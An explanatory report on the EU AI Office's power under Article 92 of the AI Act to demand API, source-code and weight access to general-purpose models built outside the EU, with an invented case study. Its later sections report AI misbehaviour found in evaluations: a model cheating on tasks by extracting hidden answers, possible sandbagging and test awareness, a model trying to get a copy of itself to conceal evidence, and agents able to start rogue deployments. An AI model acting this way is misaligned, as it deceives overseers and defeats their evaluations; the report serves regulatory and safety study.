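# The EU AI Office's power to demand access to general-purpose AI models built outside the EU

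## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and why they reach American companies

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has been able to enforce that chapter against the models' developers since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 92*, it can order a developer to open a model for evaluation "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks the Commission's new powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over the most advanced AI.

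Most of the companies the rules cover are based outside Europe. When the Commission issued guidance on the rules in July 2025, The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as makers of models that the rules would cover. All but Mistral, which is French, have their headquarters in California.

### Which models the rules cover

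The Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A system is the product people use, which combines a model with an interface, filters and other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, an early set of questions and answers, explains that the rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, whatever anyone later does with it.

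Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications, however the company releases it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds a number to this loose definition. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and the total for a training run roughly measures how much computation went into the model. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large dataset typically takes about 10^23 operations. The threshold has exceptions, since a model above it may be too narrow to qualify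 and one below it may be general enough.

These guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company that reads the Act differently has to be ready to defend its reading in court.

The Act classifies a smaller group of these models as general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Commission's Q&A describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Its examples are a model that makes it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, and a model acting autonomously that people can no longer properly control.

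Under Article 51, a model belongs in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and can contest the presumption by attaching arguments that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold. If the Commission accepts the company's arguments, the duties end when it informs the company. Developers have to reserve computing capacity well ahead of a large training run, so they will usually know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The AI Office,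 the part of the Commission that supervises these models, expects developers to contact it early in development.

Compute is a crude proxy for danger, but the developer knows the figure in advance, while capabilities only show up in tests. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. In its Q&A, the Commission put the cost of a training run at the threshold at tens of millions of euros, using 2024 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, and referred to a handful of companies developing such models. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art, but the figure was still 10^25 in the text as of 27 July 2026.

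The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Scientific Panel of independent experts that advises it. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider, including the results of capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools. Further rules on the criteria may not come soon. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February, citing an internal document, that the Commission had given them lower priority for the year. For now, classification presumably depends mostly on the compute threshold.

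### What a provider has to do

The Act places these duties on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has another firm develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. A company that adapts someone else's model rarely becomes a provider, because the Commission counts it as one only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. So when a European firm fine-tunes an American model for its own customers, the American developer will usually remain the only provider.

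Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation on matters such as the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

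Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

A provider that releases a model free of charge under a free and open licence, with its parameters public, does not have to prepare documentation for authorities or downstream companies. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

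Under all of these duties, the provider tests its own model and reports the results itself. An access decision, which is a Commission order under Article 92(3) to open a model, lets someone else check those results.

### Why the Act binds a company in California

These duties apply to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those providers are established (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). "Placing on the market" means making a model available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Commission reads this broadly to include offering the model through a programming interface, as a download, through a cloud service or inside an application. A San Francisco company with no European office that sells access to customers in Lyon has therefore placed its model on the EU market.

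The rules still apply if a company uses its model only in its own products and offers those products in the EU, because the Commission treats the model as placed on the market. Models used only for internal processes are exempt, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission says this exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

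A company can avoid the Act's rules for a model by keeping it off the EU market. The EU's power over American developers therefore depends on how much they want European customers, and it covers the models they offer in Europe.

It is less clear how the Act applies before a model's release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but some duties clearly apply during that period. A provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, and Article 55 requires it to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission acknowledged both points in its early Q&A and promised further clarification. Articles 2(8) and 55 are in tension for a model that a company has finished training and is testing privately.

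A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. Under Article 54, as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up its documentation and met its obligations, and keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years. It also cooperates with the AI Office, which may write to it instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models need no representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

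The AI Office can therefore contact a representative in the Union and get a set of documents from them. But Article 54 does not require the representative to hold the model or the programs behind it, so these can stay in the United States with the engineers who understand them.

### The AI Office, the Scientific Panel and the Code of Practice

National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but only the Commission enforces its rules for general-purpose models, so an American provider of these models deals with one regulator. Recital 31 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, describes the Commission's competence over these models as exclusive. The AI Office does the work, and its acts legally count as the Commission's. Christoph sees central enforcement as an advantage over the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities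 have enforced unevenly and, in some cases, with too few resources.

The Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert about a model, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate models on its behalf.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that shows providers how to meet their duties. Independent experts drafted it, with nearly 1,000 stakeholders taking part, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover the duties in Article 53, which apply to all providers. The third and last chapter, on safety and security, covers the duties in Article 55, which apply only to providers of models with systemic risk.

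The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had about 26 companies (Kroet, 2025). The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list, and Christoph calls it the most prominent large provider that has not signed. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

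Meta did accept a separate, similarly named EU code on the transparency of AI-generated content, as De Biase (2026) reported on 1 August 2026 in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*. That code is about telling people when AI made what they see or read, and has no bearing on access to models.

Signing the Code of Practice gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but does not prove that it complies. A company that does not sign has to devise its own way and persuade the Commission that it is adequate. The Commission may take a signatory's commitments into account when it monitors the company or sets a fine. Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories will receive more trust and other companies can expect more requests for information, in greater detail. But the duties apply equally to Google, which signed, and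 Meta, which did not, and Article 92 contains no exemption for signatories.

### When the duties and the powers began

Providers of new general-purpose models have had to comply with the Act since 2 August 2025, but for the first twelve months the AI Office could only deal with them informally. It offered to work closely with signatories and promised to treat those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. Stan (2026) reported the next day, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, that these powers apply regardless of where a provider is headquartered and that OpenAI and Anthropic are in scope. Models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

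The amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, changed several of the starting dates in Article 113 of the Act but left those for general-purpose models alone. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that serve as safety components in products, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The stated reasons were late technical standards and late preparations by national governments, and the general-purpose rules depend on neither. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the wording on providers in third countries is also unchanged. The Omnibus added to the AI Office's responsibilities by giving it sole supervision of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model.

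Article 92 requires the Commission to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations. It did so in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) (the Implementing Regulation), which it adopted on 20 July and published the next day. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so the Commission held the power to demand access for eight days before the rules for using it were in force.

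### API, source code and weights

The Implementing Regulation lists several kinds of access that the Commission may ask for, including access through APIs and access to source code and model weights. It does not define these three terms, so they have to be read in their ordinary technical sense.

An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another. An evaluator with API access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as a paying customer's software does, without seeing the model's internal workings.

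Source code is the human-readable text of the programs a developer writes to train the model, run it or add safeguards to it. It records how the developer built and operates the model, while what the model learned is stored separately.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable software and hardware can run the model without its developer's involvement. They can also alter it, for instance by training it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

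## How the AI Office comes to demand access

The AI Office can check a provider's account of its model by asking for documents under Article 91 of the Act or by testing the model under Article 92. Most cases will probably begin with documents, and many may go no further. The AI Office's reason for evaluating the model determines whether it must ask for documents first.

### Requests for information

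Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation it has to keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information needed to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach or consult anyone first. Its request must give the legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's EU representative or lawyers can answer for it, but the provider remains responsible for what the lawyers send.

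The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request for information. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) (the panel regulation) sets out the procedure. The panel member in charge of a task needs the support of at least a third of the members, which means 20 of the current 60. That member must also show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to process the request and can refuse it. If it agrees, only the members working on the task see the provider's answer. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed questions to the requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026.

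### The structured dialogue

The AI Office may invite the provider to a structured dialogue before requesting information or access. For a dialogue that precedes an access request, Article 92(7) lists three subjects: the provider's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risks, and its other procedures for reducing those risks. The Act does not specify other details, such as who attends, how long the talks last or whether anyone keeps a record.

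The dialogue is optional, but the AI Office has good reason to hold it. An access decision must specify the tools and components the provider has to make available, which is hard to do without knowing how the provider's internal systems work. The dialogue also gives the provider a chance to argue that documents would be enough.

Under Article 10 of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. An invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, as does a request for information or access. However often it restarts, the period ends after ten years at the latest, not counting any time the case spends before the Court of Justice.

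### When the AI Office can evaluate a model

Article 92(1) gives two grounds for an evaluation. Under point (a), the AI Office may assess whether a provider complies with the Act if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. This ground covers every general-purpose model, but in practice the AI Office must first have sent at least one request for information.

Point (b) allows the AI Office to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. It covers only models with systemic risk. The AI Office does not have to request information first, and because of the words "in particular", it does not need an alert either.

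The Act contains no test for when information is insufficient. Information would be insufficient if a provider withheld its test records, and it might be even if the provider handed over everything, if the records leave open whether its safeguards hold up under attack. The AI Office makes this judgement itself, and a provider that disagrees would presumably have to go to the EU courts.

On either ground, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, where representatives of the EU's member states sit. Article 92 gives the Board no veto and sets no deadline for its reply. It also doesn't require a meeting, so the AI Office can probably consult the Board in writing. Waiting for a meeting could take months. According to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), the Board met on 18 November 2026 and expected to meet next in early March, so an evaluation proposed in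 December could be delayed by three months.

An evaluation can start with a request or complaint from outside the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk and runs artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes several routes in its overview of enforcement. National market surveillance authorities, which supervise AI products in their own countries, can ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own work. A company that builds products on a model can complain about the model's provider. The institute also thinks that members of the public might complain to a national authority, which could then turn to the Commission, but it acknowledges that nobody has confirmed this reading. The AI Office does not have to open an evaluation in any of these cases.

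### Qualified alerts

The Scientific Panel can issue a qualified alert under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk. The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact point at the provider. The panel can include information it has gathered on its own initiative.

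Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office. The panel can hold a hearing to gather evidence if at least three members want one. Issuing the alert requires a simple majority of all members, which is 31 votes with the 60 experts the European Commission lists. The panel regulation justifies this threshold by the consequences an alert could have for the provider.

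The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to take measures or close the alert. The Future of Life Institute considers this speed a particular strength of the mechanism. But the two weeks start only once the alert is complete, and if the AI Office asks the panel for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it. The AI Office can also meet the deadline by deciding to send a request for information, so an alert does not guarantee an evaluation.

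After an alert, Article 90(2) allows the Commission to use its powers once it has "informed" the Board, but Article 92(1) requires it to consult the Board before any evaluation. The consultation requirement probably applies, because Article 92(1) covers evaluations that follow an alert and makes no exception for them. An alert can also concern any general-purpose model, whereas Article 92(1)(b) allows the AI Office to investigate systemic risks only in models with systemic risk. If an alert concerns any other model, the Commission may first have to designate it as a model with systemic risk.

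The Commission mentions no qualified alert in its account of the panel's meeting on 23 November 2026. The panel had existed for less than six months by then and was still working out the scope of its first projects.

### What an access decision must contain

Article 92 calls a demand for access a "request", but the provider must comply. Under Article 92(5), the people authorised to represent the provider must supply the access, and under the Implementing Regulation the request takes the form of a Commission decision. The Commission can adopt this decision without first opening the formal proceedings that may lead to a fine, so a provider that receives one has not necessarily been accused of anything.

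Under Article 92(4), the Commission's request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the period for providing access, and the fines for failing to provide it. A request for information under Article 91 must state a purpose but not reasons. The reasons matter most in an investigation of systemic risk, because the Act sets no minimum level of suspicion for one. A provider, or later a court, can at least compare the stated reasons with the access demanded.

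Article 2(1) of the Implementing Regulation requires the decision to specify the means, tools, components and conditions of access, including the time limit. The decision may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how many requests it can handle in a given time). Without such requirements, a provider could formally grant access through a connection too slow for serious testing.

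Neither the Act nor the Implementing Regulation sets a minimum or maximum period for providing access. The Commission sets the period, taking into account the interests involved and the needs of the investigation, and the period starts on the next working day. A provider can ask for an extension before the period ends, giving its reasons. When deciding, the Commission considers how well the provider has supported its request and whether a delay would harm the investigation. The provider must also give access "without undue delay", so a company that is ready in three days should not wait until the end of a three-week period.

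### Whether access is a last resort

Industry groups tried to have the order of these steps written into the Implementing Regulation when the Commission published a draft. The consultation on the draft ran from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on draft implementing regulation* (2026).

CCIA Europe (2026), the Brussels arm of a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, asked the Commission to clarify that access to a model is "only a measure of last resort". It based this on the condition in Article 92(1)(a) of the Act that existing information must be insufficient, and on Article 78(2), under which authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their work. It also wanted API access to be the preferred method once documents had proved insufficient, because deeper access could expose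 trade secrets.

BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed something similar to a "last resort" rule, though it did not use those words. It wanted the AI Office to be required to hold the structured dialogue before any access decision, and to limit access to what is "necessary and proportionate" for the stated purpose. BSA argued that the AI Office might learn from the dialogue that a provider's existing procedures and documents already address its concerns. It also objected that the draft did not tie the depth of access to the purpose of the evaluation.

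The Future of Life Institute (2026) raised the opposite concern in its response, noting that outside evaluators usually get only API access and cannot examine a model's internals, which makes their evaluations less rigorous. If the Commission had made API access the default and deeper access an exception, the AI Office might often have faced the same limits.

The industry groups got little of what they wanted. The final regulation contains no last-resort clause and no compulsory dialogue, and it lists API access alongside much deeper kinds of access without ranking them. Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". This supplies the link to purpose that BSA found missing, but "appropriate" is weaker than "necessary". Necessity appears only in Article 2(4), which obliges the provider to open all the elements of the model needed for the evaluation. Proportionality appears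 in the first recital, as a reason for making the Commission specify the access it wants. The omissions were probably deliberate, because the Commission did accept other criticism. For example, it lengthened the minimum time for answering preliminary findings from 14 days to 21.

CCIA Europe's reading of the Act is right for one of the two grounds. When the AI Office checks compliance under point (a), it has to ask for documents first. It does not have to exhaust every milder option, though, since it can skip the dialogue and demand access as soon as it finds the documents insufficient. When it investigates systemic risk under point (b), the condition about insufficient information does not apply, so access to the most advanced models is not legally a last resort. Article 78(2) applies in both cases, but it mainly limits how much the AI Office can demand rather than when.

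Providers have other arguments against an excessive demand. EU authorities must respect the general principle of proportionality, which normally means choosing the least burdensome measure that would achieve the aim. A provider might also claim a right to be heard before the Commission adopts an access decision. Recital 164 of the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, extends the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation to providers where needed. CCIA Europe cites Article 18 as a source of the right to be heard, although in a dispute about emergency measures. If the courts applied it to access decisions, providers would get part of what BSA wanted from a compulsory dialogue.

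A compulsory dialogue would also have had drawbacks. A provider could have dragged it out if there were no time limit, and any flaw in how the AI Office conducted it might have become a reason to challenge the access decision in court. Making the dialogue optional seems a sensible compromise, since the AI Office will usually want to talk to the provider anyway.

So far the Commission has chosen to start with documents, and even supporters of strict enforcement expect documents to come first. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to follow the Commission's information requests with the rest of the "escalation ladder", starting with evaluations.

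### An invented case

Suppose Fernhill, an invented company in San Francisco, sells access to a model in the EU. Training the model took 5 × 10^25 floating-point operations, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. Fernhill states in its safety report that the model refuses to help people break into computer networks. In December 2026, security researchers publish evidence that intruders used the model to attack a Spanish hospital, and the AI Office starts looking into the matter in January.

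| Date in 2027 | What happens | Legal basis | Deadline in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The AI Office writes to Fernhill's representative in Dublin, asking for the tests behind the safety report by 1 February. | AI Act, Article 91(1) and (4) | None. The Commission chooses the date. |
| 27 January | Fernhill asks for two more weeks and explains why. The Commission agrees to 15 February. | Implementing Regulation, Article 13(2) | Fernhill must ask before 1 February passes. The Commission has no deadline for its answer. |
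| 8 March | The AI Office finds Fernhill's answer insufficient, because it contains summaries of the tests but no transcripts. | AI Act, Article 92(1)(a) | None |
| 10 March | The AI Office invites Fernhill to a structured dialogue, and two meetings follow. | AI Act, Article 92(7) | None. The step is optional. |
| 6 April | The Scientific Panel issues a qualified alert, with 34 of its 60 members in favour. | AI Act, Article 90(1)(a); panel regulation, Article 18 | None |
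| 16 April | The AI Office informs the Board of the alert and decides to pursue an evaluation. | AI Act, Article 90(2); panel regulation, Article 19 | Two weeks from a complete alert |
| 19 April | The AI Office consults the Board in writing and has its replies by 30 April. | AI Act, Article 92(1) | None |
| 11 May | The Commission adopts an access decision that requires Fernhill to provide API access by 1 June. | AI Act, Article 92(3) and (4); Implementing Regulation, Article 2(1) | None. The Commission chooses the date. |

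The decision cites both grounds for an evaluation. The stated purpose is to find out whether Fernhill's safeguards withstand determined misuse, and the stated reasons are the hospital attack, the missing transcripts and the panel's alert. The decision also lists the fines for failing to provide access. It requires a connection that can handle at least 600 requests a minute, because the evaluators plan to send 300,000 test prompts. A single run would take a little over eight hours at that rate, compared with about three and a half days at 60 requests a minute.

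In Fernhill's case, the procedure takes four months. The law fixes the length of only one step, allowing two weeks for dealing with the alert, so the procedure could easily have taken a year if the AI Office had been slow to read Fernhill's answer or the Board had been slow to reply.

The AI Office could also have acted much faster. Because Fernhill's model poses systemic risk, the AI Office could have relied on point (b) in January, consulted the Board and issued an access decision without a request for information, dialogue or alert. If the model had been an ordinary general-purpose model, the AI Office would have needed the letter of 11 January and the finding of 8 March before it could evaluate the model.

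## How deep the access can go and what each level shows

In its access decision in Fernhill's case, the Commission demanded only API access, but it could have asked for much more. Article 92(3) of the Act names only APIs and source code but allows other means of access. Article 2(2) of the Commission's Implementing Regulation also names internal access, model weights, the model's hosting infrastructure, and access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model. It also names employee-level access, meaning any level of access that the provider gives its own staff.

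The list is open-ended because it covers what access "may include". The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. A provider that gave access to everything listed in the decision, but blocked the evaluators' test prompts as suspicious traffic, would probably be in breach.

### What each kind of access shows

Researchers usually classify access by how much of the model's inner workings an evaluator can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels. Black-box access is what an ordinary API provides, sometimes with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and lets evaluators fine-tune it, or train it further on their own data. White-box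 access gives a full view of the internals and more control over the fine-tuning. The Implementing Regulation's categories don't correspond exactly to these levels because they describe what the provider has to open.

**API access.** With ordinary API access, an evaluator can see whether the model refuses a request, how many test tasks it solves, and whether a known trick gets past its safeguards. A dangerous answer proves that the model can produce one, but finding none proves much less, because evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts and their results depend on how well they write them. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a specific trigger sets off). Evaluators may also struggle to tell whether a poor result comes from a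 lack of ability, a refusal or a filter in front of the model.

A provider can build an API that reveals more, for example by letting evaluators turn off the filters or see log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text. Log-probabilities are useful for studying rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who only reads outputs needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that answer directly.

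The Implementing Regulation does not define **internal access**, but it probably means using the company's own tools and the model versions available only to its staff. An evaluator could then repeat the company's tests on the same systems, but would see only what those tools display.

An evaluator with access to the **source code** can check whether a filter described in the safety report exists, how suspicious a request must be before the filter blocks it, and what happens to a blocked request. The evaluator can learn little from the code about whether the model can help design a weapon, because that depends on the weights.

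BSA argued that access to source code adds no value and could expose proprietary information to competitors. It asked the Commission to remove source code from the list. Its argument has some merit for tests of dangerous capabilities, but not for checks on safeguards. Removing it would also have achieved little, because the Act itself names source code.

Evaluators with access to a model's weights can run it without the provider's filters and usage limits. They can read its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and fine-tune it to check for abilities that its safety training had hidden. The weights do not show what was in the training data or how well the filters around the model work in practice.

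BSA wanted the Commission to remove weights from the list as well. It pointed out that regulators otherwise expect developers to guard weights closely, and warned that governments with weaker security or less respect for the rule of law could demand them too. It argued that the AI Office could fully achieve its aims with controlled API access and audit trails, joint testing, or secure environments that leave the weights in the developer's custody. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response to the draft, called access to weights and infrastructure particularly important for detecting risks that API tests miss. It also welcomed the list for making long court battles over the meaning of Article 92(3) less likely.

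Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can use some grey-box and white-box tools through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Implementing Regulation refers to "access to model weights" but does not explicitly require that the Commission receive a copy. An access decision could therefore let evaluators study activations or fine-tune the model on the provider's premises, which would reduce the risk of the weights being stolen.

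**Hosting infrastructure.** Access to the servers lets evaluators check which version of a model European customers are using and whether it is the version being tested. They can also check which hidden instructions and filters the provider has added, and whether its monitoring works. But they still have to test the model itself to learn what it can do.

BSA pointed out that many models run on cloud platforms owned by other companies, and a provider may have no legal right to let the Commission into them. Once a provider has published a model's weights, independent operators may also run thousands of copies. BSA asked the Commission to limit this kind of access to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, and to create a separate procedure for hosting companies. Article 2 contains neither change. If a provider can't grant access to the servers, the Commission may have to rely on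 the provider's own systems or the hosting company's cooperation. This matters less for open-weight models, since evaluators can download the weights and run them on their own servers.

The Implementing Regulation does not define **system state** either. For a language model, it presumably covers the activations, the text the model is currently processing, and the tools it is allowed to use. Evaluators can learn a lot by changing these. For example, if they find a pattern of activations that appears when the model recognises a test, they could suppress it and ask the same question again. If the model then gave a dangerous answer, the original result would have understated the risk.

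BSA objected to the word "modify", arguing that Article 92 is a power to evaluate models, not to intervene in them. It feared that evaluators could change how a live model behaves, and wanted the text to say only "inspect". That concern is reasonable, but altering a model's internal state is also a standard research method. Charnock and colleagues list it among the techniques that can uncover capabilities that tests of inputs and outputs miss entirely. The Commission kept "modify" but changed the draft's confusing phrase "system state interaction with the model" to refer to the system state "during interaction with the model". This wording suggests that evaluators would make changes within their own session, not to the service customers use.

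Employee-level access depends on how the company works. If its safety team uses a version of the model that never refuses, evaluators can ask for that version. Shortly after the draft came out, the Dutch business association AI & Partners called this "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard", as PPC Land (2026) reported. A company that lets hundreds of engineers handle its weights would have to offer more access than one that restricts the weights to a few people. The final text partly addresses this by adding that access "is not limited to" what employees have, so a company cannot protect a component simply by denying its own staff access to it.

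CCIA Europe considered the whole list disproportionate. It said the draft gave the Commission "unlimited" access, in strong contrast to Article 92(3), and that employee-level access went far beyond the standards in similar EU laws. But its quotation of Article 92(3) stops just before the words "including source code", which makes the contrast look sharper than it is. Even BSA describes the article's wording as deliberately open-ended, though tied to the purpose of the evaluation.

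A provider would probably have more success challenging a specific demand than the list itself, because access has to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. The Commission would struggle to explain, for example, why it needed a model's weights to check whether the provider had published a summary of its training content.

### The evidence against relying on API tests

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Uuk quotes its warning that the set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning the model could have deliberately performed below its ability. METR also said it had too little information about the model to interpret some of the results. Uuk concludes that nobody could have detected deliberate underperformance without access to the model's internal reasoning.

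METR has received more access since then. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could use both the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual safeguards, and could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its coding software and answered questions about the model's risks. METR still accessed the model only through an API.

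Even so, METR could not reliably measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. When it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

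METR had already caught much of the cheating and was struggling with how to score it, so this case does not show that access to the weights would have solved the problem. Better test tasks might have helped more. The model's behaviour is a stronger argument for deep access. During testing, METR observed that the model showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also reported incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

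METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to internal systems. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators at Apollo Research had a similar worry about an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception might partly reflect its awareness that it was being tested.

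Evaluators have also gained access to models that companies use internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, the raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that these companies' AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second such exercise, from August to October 2026, and a September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic.

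All of this access was voluntary. Companies could withdraw from the early 2026 exercise without anyone announcing it and redact non-public information about themselves. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. An access decision does not depend on the provider's goodwill in this way.

Charnock and colleagues make the broadest case for deeper access, but their paper is a review and proposal with no new experiments. They found in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. The research showing that such access can reveal dangerous capabilities and possible sandbagging therefore comes from open models. The same techniques would probably work on closed models, but little direct evidence shows how much more they would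 reveal in a leading commercial model. METR does not list access to weights in its accounts of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation or the early 2026 exercise, so a Commission demand for weights could go further than both.

What evaluators can find also depends on how long they have access. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Uuk asked the Commission to match the length of an evaluation to the model's complexity and risk, and to allow extensions. Article 2 of the final regulation does not specify how long evaluators should keep their access, so the access decision needs to specify it.

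### Fernhill's model with and without safeguards

Suppose the evaluators in the Fernhill case start work in June 2027. As part of their tests, they ask the model to break into 200 simulated computer networks. Fernhill has trained the model to refuse such requests, and it runs separate filters that block suspicious prompts and answers. Fernhill also has a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it never trained to refuse. All the numbers below are invented.

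| Version tested | Access the evaluators need | Networks broken into, out of 200 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model as sold | Ordinary API access | 12 | 6% |
| The same model with its filters off | API access with control over the filters | 34 | 17% |
| The helpful-only version with the filters off | API access to a version that customers cannot use | 124 | 62% |
| The model as sold, with its filters off, after the evaluators fine-tune it to comply | Weights, or an API that allows unrestricted fine-tuning | 118 | 59% |

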